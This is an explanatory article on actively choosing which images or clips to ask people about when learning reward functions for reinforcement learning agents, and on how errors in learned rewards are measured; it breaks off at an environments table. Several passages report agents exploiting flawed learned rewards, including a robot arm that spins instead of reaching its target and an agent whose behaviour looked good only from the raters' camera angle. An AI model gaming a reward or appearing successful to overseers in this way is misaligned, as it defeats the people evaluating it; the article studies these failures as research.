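# Active selection of queries for learning reward functions from images

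## Learning a reward function from a person's answers about images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from observations. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, often with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

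When nobody can write the reward as a program, a person can answer questions about some of what the agent has seen, and a neural network called the reward model can learn from those answers to predict the reward of everything else. The agent may see millions of images, but the person is willing to answer perhaps a few thousand questions. Active selection of queries means using a computed criterion to decide which images or clips to ask about.

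### Why a reward is hard to program from pixels

Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster. If the observation includes the coordinates of both, one line of code can compute a usable reward, which is the negative of the distance between them. A camera image contains pixel values instead of coordinates. A small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 of these values.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm on this task in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, and describe the usual workarounds. The engineer either builds a vision system that locates the objects or adds sensors, such as the thermal cameras that earlier projects used to track liquids and the accelerometers they used to detect the state of a door. Either way, the engineer does by hand the perception work that learning from pixels was meant to automate, and has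 to repeat it for the next task.

A reward based on something easy to measure can fail. In another of their tasks, the arm had to drape a cloth over a box. When the reward depended only on the gripper's distance from its final position, the arm learned to move there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. A person can see this failure immediately in the camera image, and reward learning uses such judgements as data.

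### The learning loop

Most systems of this kind run the same cycle, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up to Atari games and simulated robots:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the observations and actions.
2. From this store the program assembles a candidate pool of unlabelled images or segments (a segment is a short clip of consecutive observations and actions).
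3. A selection rule picks some of the candidates and turns them into queries. A query is one question, with the observations shown.
4. The person answers. In many experiments a simulated teacher, a program that knows the true reward, answers in the person's place.
5. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
6. The policy trains on the predicted reward as if it came from the environment, and the cycle starts again.

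Querying stops when the person has given the total number of answers allowed, called the budget. In Christiano and colleagues' version, these steps run at the same time, so the agent keeps training while the person decides on an answer.

A person can label only a small fraction of the images. Singh and colleagues asked 50 questions during the cloth task, which ran for 25,000 time steps, or about four hours, on the robot. At four seconds an answer, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' paid raters, labelling all 25,000 images would have taken nearly 28 hours.

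Training a policy is harder when the reward model keeps changing, because the policy's objective shifts and the stored experience carries rewards from an outdated model. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe one method that recomputes the predicted reward of all past experience after every refit, and they identify the computation this requires as its main limitation.

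Asking every question at the start would avoid this, but it fails because a policy that trains on predicted reward drifts toward observations with high predictions, including those where the prediction is wrong. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) call these errors delusions in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. When a robot's behaviour exposed one, a person labelled those episodes, and the team refitted the reward model and trained a new policy. They typically did this two or three times per task.

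In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of a person's answers during training depended a good deal on the task. Their full method starts from 80 images of success and treats the images the agent collects as examples of failure. On the mug task, it failed all ten trials without queries and succeeded every time with 25 answers. On the cloth task, it succeeded every time with or without the answers.

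### The kinds of question and their losses

Each kind of question has a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the answers. Training minimizes this loss.

The most direct query is to show the person one image and ask for a score. The usual loss is the squared error, (r(o) − y)², where r(o) is the predicted reward of observation o and y is the person's score. If the person picks a category instead ("good", "neutral", "bad"), the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen category. A score on a five-point scale can provide up to about 2.3 bits of information, but people struggle to score consistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a reference point, since the person judges each item in isolation.

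Scores can also be harder to learn from than comparisons for purely numerical reasons, even without human inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues had a program report the exact total reward of each clip, and fitted the model to these scores by squared error. On the simulated robots, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. In Atari, where they had effectively reduced the rewards to their sign, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

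A yes-or-no answer about whether the task succeeded is easier to give. The reward model is then a classifier that outputs the probability p of success, and the loss for one image is −log p after a yes and −log(1 − p) after a no. Singh and colleagues used log p as the reward. An image with p = 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1 and one with p = 0.01 gets about −4.6, so the reward often rises gradually as the agent nears the goal.

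The yes/no question yields little information early in training, when nearly every image shows a failure. If the learner already expects failure with 99% probability, the answer provides 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. A "no" also doesn't show how close the agent came to succeeding.

In a comparison, the person sees two segments and picks the better one. To learn a reward from such choices one needs a rule that connects the two, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired contests. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two segments. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

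P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

The loss is −log P if the person picked the first segment and −log(1 − P) if they picked the second. Chess ratings work on the same principle, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

If R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 2, then P = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first segment and 1.31 if they choose the second. Adding 5 to both sums leaves P unchanged, so comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues rescale the predictions to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them. A comparison also reveals little about single images. If the person chooses the first segment, the loss gradient has the same size (0.27 here) for every frame's predicted reward, pushing it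 up in the first segment and down in the second, whichever frame the person had in mind.

People sometimes click the wrong answer, which can produce a large loss under the plain formula. If the sums differ by 10, one mistaken click produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the model's probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Their raters could also call two segments equal, which counts as half a preference for each, or decline to compare them, which removes the pair from the data.

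A deeper objection to the formula comes from Knox and others, who, as Kaufmann and colleagues report, constructed cases in which comparisons generated this way do not determine the reward. Knox's group suggests that people judge a clip by its regret, roughly how far each action falls short of the best one available. But computing regret requires the optimal policy, which is what we are trying to find.

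Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips that each lasted one to two seconds. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and when clips were very short, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Singh and colleagues add that comparing clips is hard at the start of training, when all of them may be equally bad. Despite this effort, each comparison gives at most one bit of information, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out.

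Sketching a reward curve gets far more out of a minute. In Cabi and colleagues' interface the person moves through a video and draws a line between 0 and 1 for the progress toward the goal, which produces hundreds of labelled frames per minute. The annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often not on the overall scale, so the loss uses mostly the order. For two frames of the same episode whose sketched values differ by more than 0.2, the predictions should differ by at least 0.1 in the same direction:

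loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1).

If the sketch puts the frames at 0.3 and 0.6 while the model predicts 0.50 and 0.45, the loss is 0.15. A second term, with ten times the weight, trains the model to recognize success by penalizing predictions below 0.9 for frames sketched above 0.85 and predictions above 0.7 for frames sketched below 0.85.

An episode of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs of frames, so one sketch replaces many comparisons, though most of them are nearly redundant. Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to be hard where speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking, because people cannot reliably say which of two moments is further along. Other researchers have since used sketching for agents in a 3D world.

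A concept label is an answer about a named feature of an observation, such as whether a door is open or how far the mug is from the coaster, rather than about its reward. The loss is computed on the feature, again using squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. The label doesn't show whether an open door is good or bad, so a second function has to turn concepts into reward. A network that makes all its predictions through such named features is called a concept bottleneck. The same concept predictor can then be used for several rewards. Each feature needs its own answer, so labelling ten features of one image takes ten answers. Kaufmann and colleagues note that feature-level answers can be easier to learn from, but that useful features are difficult to find and that people sometimes find an abstract judgement harder than an intuitive one about the whole clip.

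### What changes when the observations are images

A reward model that receives coordinates has to learn only how the reward depends on them, but one that receives images must also use the same few answers to learn which patterns of pixels matter. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the reward model for images started from 150 answered queries, compared with 8 when the same method used direct measurements of the robot's state. The image model started from more answers even though its encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into a shorter list of features, was already pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

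A reward model can also take its features from elsewhere. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the reward model uses the output of an encoder trained together with the agent. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses encoders pretrained on video. Its experiments changed the lighting, the scene's appearance or a moving background in the unlabelled clips only, and performance stayed strong in every case.

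Asking a person about two neighbouring frames gives nearly the same answer twice. Cabi and colleagues' robot acted ten times a second, so a 20-second episode gave 200 images a tenth of a second apart. A rule that takes the highest-scoring candidates tends to select neighbouring frames together, because near-identical images get near-identical scores.

An image can also leave out information that the reward depends on. A single frame does not show speed, and for Atari games Christiano and colleagues predicted the reward from the last four frames. The person's view can be incomplete too. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent whose behaviour looked good only from the raters' camera angle.

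If a feature of the images is irrelevant to the task but correlates with success, the person's answers fit it as well as they fit the real goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents small grid worlds designed to make a reward model confuse the two. In one, the agent has to pick up a key. During training most keys are yellow and most other objects are not, so "pick up something yellow" explains the comparisons about as well as "pick up the key". At test time the colours are random. In another, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. The agent stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but a policy can keep the water calm anywhere by standing still. Standard learning from comparisons often produced a reward function that favoured these irrelevant features.

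More answers of the same kind may not improve the learned reward function. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave a reward model 52,326 simulated comparisons of a robot arm reaching for a target. The inputs were measurements rather than images, and included joint angles and velocities that the true reward did not depend on. The model ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun, reaching the target 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved performance. The background of a camera image cannot be removed as cleanly, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe an approximation in which the person marks the regions that mattered for a comparison and the program randomly alters the rest while keeping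 the answer the same.

### Learning a reward, a concept predictor or a policy

Studies of query selection differ in what they train on the answers. Some train a reward function and then use it to train a policy. Some train a concept predictor, which maps an image to named features and may not involve a reward at all. Others train a policy directly from comparisons. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one such method, which keeps a probability distribution over policies, draws two of them, and has an expert compare the resulting behaviour. They say that this direct approach may use data very inefficiently, and that many methods estimate a reward-like function first for this reason.

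The same query can be valuable for one of these purposes and worthless for another. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that incurs a fixed penalty for each reward it chooses to observe and tries to maximise total reward minus total penalties. One test environment is a long corridor that forks at the end. Every policy has to go down the corridor, so knowing the rewards along it cannot change any decision, and the agent should observe rewards only beyond the fork. For someone who wants an accurate reward function, the corridor rewards matter because the agent passes through the corridor on every run, so errors there weigh heavily in any average over the images it sees. For training a concept predictor, the corridor images are useful if they show features that the predictor still gets wrong, regardless of their rewards.

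Even within the first group, outputs can mean different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods for judging robot behaviour by what their outputs represent, because success probabilities, completion percentages, preference scores and expected returns are all called rewards. An output of 0.5 may mean a 50% chance that the task is finished, or that the task is half done. An image of a half-finished task would be a sensible query for a model that predicts success probability if its uncertainty is real, but a poor one for a model that predicts completion if it has already seen many half-finished tasks.

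### The basic idea of active learning

Choosing which examples to label is an old problem in machine learning, called active learning. The learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It scores each unlabelled example with an acquisition function, gets labels for the highest-scoring ones, retrains, and repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

In a toy case, 1,000 images of a door are ordered by how far open it is, and a person counts the door as open from some unknown point onward. If active selection always picks the middle image of the range that still contains this boundary, ten answers locate it exactly. Ten randomly chosen images would leave, on average, a stretch of about 180 images undecided if the boundary lies near the middle.

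Real images do not come in such an order, the person makes mistakes, and the learner has to discover from the same answers that the angle of the door matters. How much of the saving remains in practice is an empirical question. Kaufmann and colleagues report that criteria based on uncertainty often beat random selection in comparative studies, but random selection has done surprisingly well in some.

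How well the score selects queries depends largely on whether it measures uncertainty that more answers would remove. Suppose several reward models, trained separately on the same answers (an ensemble), all give a 50% chance that the person prefers the first of two clips. The clips may well be equally good, and the answer will be close to a coin toss. If instead half of the models are nearly sure of the first clip and half of the second, an answer will show which half is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' grid world, the models would split this way over a yellow ball and a blue key if some had learned "key" and others "yellow". If all of them had learned "yellow", they would agree, and a score based on their disagreement would be low for the one comparison that could have exposed the mistake.

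In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary active learning, the pool of images depends on earlier choices. The answers shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines which images enter the pool next. Two selection rules that start from the same pool will soon choose among different images, so a difference in the final return may come from the questions themselves or from where the early answers happened to send the agent.

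## What counts as error in a learned reward function

To compare two ways of choosing queries, we need to measure how wrong each resulting reward model is. Researchers use several measures, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

In an example environment with 100 possible images, the goal image has a reward of 1 and the other 99 have a reward of 0. An episode lasts 20 steps. The agent needs 10 steps to reach the goal and can stay there for the other 10, so the best possible return is 10. Model A adds 5 to the true reward of every image. Model B is exact except for one image, a close view of a wall, which it scores at 2. The agent can also reach this wall in 10 steps.

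An agent trained on model A goes to the goal, because every route earns the same extra 100 and only reaching the goal earns more. An agent trained on model B goes to the wall and stays there. Its predicted return is 20, but its true return is 0.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 25 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy on comparisons | 100% | 99% |
| False positive rate (threshold 0.5) | 100% | 1% |
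| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 0.44 |
| Regret | 0 | 10 |
| Normalised return | 1 | 0 |

The useless model scores much better than the good one on mean squared error and false positive rate, and only one point worse on accuracy.

### Error on single images

The mean squared error over N test images is

MSE = (1/N) Σ (r̂(oᵢ) − r(oᵢ))²,

where r̂ is the predicted reward and r the true one. Model B makes one error of 2, which gives 4/100 = 0.04. If the wall made up one image in 10,000, the error would drop to 0.0004 and the agent would still go there. An average over images treats the wall as a rare case, but it is exactly the kind of image that a policy drifts toward in training.

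A limit on the largest error would be more useful. If no prediction is off by more than ε on any image the agent can reach, the predicted return of every policy is off by at most ε/(1−γ), and the trained policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the best one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is a loss of up to 2. But nobody can measure the largest error over unlabelled images.

Some studies report the mean absolute error, (1/N) Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) use it in *RoboReward* for the scores from 1 to 5 that a model gives to whole robot videos. (If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2, so an error just below 1 is only a modest improvement on a constant guess.) On three simulated manipulation tasks, they trained policies with reward models of varying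 accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out episodes and the policy's performance. This is decent evidence that error on a test set can predict how well a policy will perform. But their policies had already learned from demonstrations and only needed fine-tuning, so they probably encountered fewer unfamiliar images than a policy trained from scratch would.

The false positive rate counts only the errors that attract the agent. With a threshold that separates good images from bad,

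false positive rate = (bad images scored as good) / (all bad images).

An image that the model wrongly scores as bad can make the agent miss a reward, but the agent may head for one wrongly scored as good. This makes the rate a natural measure for ReQueST, a method that generates the images it asks about. However, the rate depends on the threshold. Model A scores all 99 bad images above 0.5, but a threshold of 5.5 would reduce its rate to zero. The rate also doesn't measure how far above the threshold an image scores, which matters because the agent heads for the highest-scoring image.

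### Error in the order

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the item the person preferred. Adding a constant to the scores or rescaling them does not change it, and it can be computed without knowing the true reward, so it can also be used with real people. In the example, 99 pairs contain items with different true rewards, and all of them include the goal. Model B ranks 98 of these pairs correctly, but the one it gets wrong, goal against wall, determines where the agent goes. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm had the same problem on a larger scale.

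The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards for robot tasks from images, reports accuracy by the size of the difference in true reward. Accuracy exceeds 80% for differences between 0.06 and 0.7, then falls for larger ones, which should be easier to rank. It falls because two states can look nearly the same but have very different rewards, for instance just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. Frames of random behaviour were much harder to rank than frames of expert behaviour because their rewards differ less. An agent that starts from scratch produces mostly random behaviour, so a test on expert videos overestimates how accurately the reward function will rank that agent's frames.

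A related measure is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the person's choices. Unlike accuracy, it penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) recommends it mainly for comparing methods, since a value such as −0.4 has no direct behavioural meaning.

If an active selection rule picks the pairs on which the models disagree, those pairs are harder than average, and accuracy on them will look poor even if the model is good. A fair comparison of selection rules therefore needs to test every rule on the same separate test set.

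Correlation with the true reward usually means Pearson correlation, ρ = cov(r̂, r) / (σ(r̂) σ(r)), where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Model B has a Pearson correlation of 0.44, partly because so few images have any reward that the false 2 for the wall accounts for much of the variation. If half of the images were worth 1, the same mistake would leave the correlation at 0.92. The Spearman correlation in the original example is 0.70, since the wall ranks only one place above the goal.

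### Error in the behaviour

Let J(π) be the expected true return of policy π, π* the best policy, and π̂ the policy trained on the learned reward. Then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

The normalised return is J(π̂) / J(π_full), where π_full is a policy trained with full information, usually the true reward. An agent with a normalised return of 0.9 collects 90% of the return that π_full collects.

Most papers on reward learning report some measure of how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs, which is what people actually care about. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It requires a full training run for each reward model. If the policy fails, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the reward. The policy can also succeed when the reward is wrong. In the paper's example, a person prefers state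 A to B and B to C, but the model ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but when A is out of reach it goes to C, the worst of the three. Kaufmann and colleagues add that in areas such as medicine or driving one often cannot run the policy at all, and that estimating its value from recorded data also mixes errors in the reward with errors in the policy.

A policy trained alongside its reward model can also make the model look better than it is. Gleave and colleagues tested this on two versions of a method that learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal, and a policy trained on the true reward got a return of −5.19. The policies trained alongside the learned rewards got −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. *On The Fragility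 of Learned Reward Functions* studies such failures and calls them relearning failures. The final return in the learning loop therefore measures all the parts together and doesn't show whether the reward model would work for another agent.

### Differences that leave behaviour unchanged

Model A is harmless because adding the same amount to every return does not change the ranking of policies. Multiplying every return by the same positive factor also preserves the ranking, and comparisons cannot determine that factor. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) represent a reward by a list of weights w, note that w and cw give the same true preferences for any positive c, and cap the length of w at 1.

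The constant is harmless only if the agent cannot affect the episode's length, because adding c to every step adds cT to an episode of T steps. Suppose reaching the goal ended the episode. Under model A, an agent that reached the goal in 10 steps would collect 51, while one that wandered for all 20 steps would collect 100, so training would teach the agent to avoid the goal. If the constant were −5 instead of +5, the agent would look for the quickest way to end the episode, whether by reaching the goal or going off a cliff. Equal-length comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, so in such environments someone has to set it another way.

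Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, the agent gains 1 for each step toward the goal and loses 1 for each step away, and walking in a circle earns nothing. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes as the episode gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot change. Shaping can thus alter the reward of every single step and leave the best policy as it was. (Where episodes end, the potential should be zero in every final state, or the leftover term will favour some endings over others.)

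The mathematics also works in reverse. Andrew Ng and others proved in 1999 that any added term that is not shaping will change the best policy for some environment and some original reward. So Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some bounded potential Φ, where a is the action. With endless episodes and γ below 1, this covers constants too, since a potential of c/(γ−1) everywhere adds exactly c per step.

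### EPIC: removing the harmless part first

Gleave and colleagues built a distance between reward functions, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), that does not require training a policy. EPIC is a pseudometric because the distance between equivalent rewards is zero even when they are not identical, which a true metric would not allow.

1. Choose a coverage distribution, meaning a collection of transitions (state, action, next state) on which to compare the rewards.
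2. Convert each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from the data, and E is the average over the draws. The distance is the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution.

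The second step removes shaping because the Φ terms cancel. Shaping adds −Φ(s) both to the reward for leaving s and to the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. Φ(s′) cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. The Pearson distance then ignores scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Skipping the canonical form can make equivalent rewards look different. For example, a common check correlates the predicted returns of whole episodes with their true returns, but the leftover −Φ(s₀) varies between episodes that start in different states. In a test with a point moving on a line, this check gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, not far from what unrelated rewards would get. EPIC gave them a distance below 0.001.

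If a model scores one image at a time, so that R(s, a, s′) = f(s), the terms in f(s) cancel and the formula reduces to γ(f(s′) − f̄), where f̄ is the average score. If the true reward also depends on only one image, EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two sets of scores. In the goal-and-wall example, with all images equally common, this distance is 0 for model A and 0.53 for model B.

That number still depends on how often the wall appears in the data. If the wall appears in one image in 10,000 and the goal still appears in one in 100, model B's distance falls to 0.10. Gleave and colleagues tested a case much like this in their maze. Their Mirage reward is identical to the true one, except that a spot on the far side of the wall gives more reward than the goal. Here are the EPIC distances, multiplied by 1,000, for three coverage distributions.

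| Reward function | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture of both | True return after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked better than both learned rewards when judged on random behaviour, and perfect when judged on expert behaviour. Only the mixture of the two got around the wall and then strayed far enough to reach the false goal. The choice of distribution mattered little for the ordinary learned rewards, and low distances went with high returns even in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

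In finite environments, the regret from using the wrong reward is also bounded. It is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1−γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward (its root mean square), and K is a factor for how much more often the two optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution does. Regret therefore goes to zero as D does, but the bound is very loose in practice. In an endless version of the goal-and-wall example with γ = 0.99, K is at least 100 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.1, so the bound is at least 16,000 × D. No policy can collect more than 100, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.006.

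### DARD and STARC

EPIC's canonical form combines every state with every other as if the agent could jump between them. A learned reward that takes both states as input has never seen such pairs. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room: the model will output some number for this, and the number is likely to be arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves:

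C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. (The last term still pairs an S′ with an S″ that may not follow it, but the two are at least close.) For a reward that scores single images, this comes down to the score of the next image minus the average score of the images the agent could have reached instead. The Pearson distance follows as before. In two simulated domains, one with several moving agents and one with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. The price is that DARD no longer covers changes in how the environment works, which EPIC was meant to cover.

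Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to the theory behind both. DARD comes without a regret bound. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the reward numbers, and these can be huge while all policies get nearly the same return, so a small distance can go with the worst possible choice of policy. Their remedy is a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, with three steps: convert each reward R to a canonical form c(R), divide by its size n(c(R)), and measure the distance between the results. One suitable canonical form is

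c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, for example a random one, can expect from s under R. The average over next states S′ removes one more harmless difference. If an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, paying 1 for either is the same as paying 2 for one and nothing for the other.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

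J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for a constant U that depends on the environment. In words, following R₂ costs at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the whole range of returns under R₁. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch of policies that R₂ approves really is costly. Skalse and colleagues also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version closest to them, and another choice of norm raised it to 0.873. That is an improvement, though EPIC was hardly useless.

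Their paper also gives a short argument against plain squared error. If any non-constant reward is scaled down to a millionth of its size, the squared error between it and its negative is practically zero, even though the two rank all policies in opposite order.

### Why these distances are awkward with images

A set of camera images is usually collected by running some policy, so the coverage distribution leaves out the states that policy doesn't reach. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the sample contains few of the possible transitions, which is the normal case for images.

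DARD requires images of possible next states. These can come from a simulator that can return to an earlier state, or from a network trained to generate them. If the network's images are blurred or slightly wrong, the reward model again has to score inputs unlike those it saw in training. Wulfe and colleagues leave visual domains to future work. STARC doesn't need such a network, because V can be estimated from samples of real transitions, but that estimate comes from another learned model with its own errors. The estimated distances can be far off even without images. When Skalse and colleagues tested a simulated arm whose state is 11 numbers, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order was right, so these estimates can be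 used to rank reward models, but the figure for a single model means little.

The theory also assumes that the reward depends on the state, which a single image may not show in full. When it doesn't, no model given only one image can reach zero error, however many questions the person answers.

All three distances compare the learned reward with a known true one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that real tasks rarely come with a known true reward, so EPIC alone gives little insight into accuracy on them. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one reference model on a very large set of human answers and measuring other models against it. By the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's own distance from the true reward, which remains unknown. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025)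 instead measures how well a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories agree with those implied by the reward function. Since a policy produces a distribution of trajectories, this is close to testing whether the policy the person would choose is also the one the reward function scores highest.

### Good scores that do not carry over

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examined the measures that robotics researchers use when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as path length and comfort. One group of measures looks at the weights. The most common is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the user's weights w:

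alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

The other group measures the behaviour, for example by the relative reward, which is the user's reward for the robot's chosen path divided by the user's reward for the best path.

In their first example, a vehicle trades path length against jerky motion. The user's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 in reward and the second loses 0.52. When the destination is moved, the second estimate produces the user's ideal path and the first loses 0.17. Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates on either route, and choosing the estimate with the better relative reward on the first route gives the worse one for the second.

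They prove that for any alignment short of perfect, there are problems in which the loss of reward is arbitrarily large, and that a near-perfect relative reward in training does not guarantee one above zero in a test environment. Such worst cases can be very contrived, so the experiments matter more. Across three planning problems with randomly drawn weights, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45, and in some cases the correlation was negative. For some users, an alignment of about 0.95 went with less than a quarter of the best relative reward (after rescaling). The average correlation between relative reward in one environment and in another was 0.44 and 0.48 for the two driving problems and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks.

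Alignment has no counterpart for a network that reads pixels, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. It can be used again with a concept bottleneck if the reward is a weighted sum of the concepts. The finding about transfer applies directly to images, so a return measured in one kitchen does not show how well the learned reward function would work in another.

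### What recent benchmarks of image-based rewards measure

Most benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test general reward models that judge robot videos, and they use human annotations as ground truth. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 22 vision-language models score 2,831 real-robot episodes from 14 types of robot on a scale of 1 to 5. Recorded demonstrations are mostly successes, so the team made failures from them by cutting videos short or by changing the instruction for an unedited video. The benchmark tests only final scores, so a model could do well on it and still give poor rewards in the middle of an episode.

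In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) score every frame and report mean absolute error and Spearman correlation. Their 3,156 episodes show a robot handling parcels or medicine bottles, with each stage and each mistake marked. The true progress values are constructed to rise in a straight line through each stage and fall during a marked mistake, no faster than they rose before it. Mistakes take up 461 frames in the parcel data, compared with more than 584,000 frames with stage labels. As with the wall image, a model could probably miss every mistake with hardly any effect on its average error.

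Many papers report how well the predicted scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. Liang and colleagues object that a score based only on elapsed time would pass this test. Their own benchmark uses 1,117 videos of real robots and focuses on cases in which elapsed time is a poor guide to success: the arm moves but nothing happens, the object ends up in the wrong place, a finished step comes undone, or the camera cannot see the outcome. They tested 27 reward models. The best ranked whole episodes well enough to be used for filtering data. Frame by frame, however, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task, and no model signalled that the decisive view was missing. Lee and colleagues' model, for example, filtered finished episodes well but was the worst at detecting lost progress.

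### Environments, and why their scores do not average

The table lists simulated environments that studies of query selection commonly use.

| Environment | Task | Observation | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | Video games | Four stacked grey frames | Game score |
| Car Racing | Driving around a track | Colour image from above | Return: track covered, minus a penalty for time |
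| MiniGrid | Small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles | Coded grid view or rendered image | Success rate, or a return that falls with time taken |
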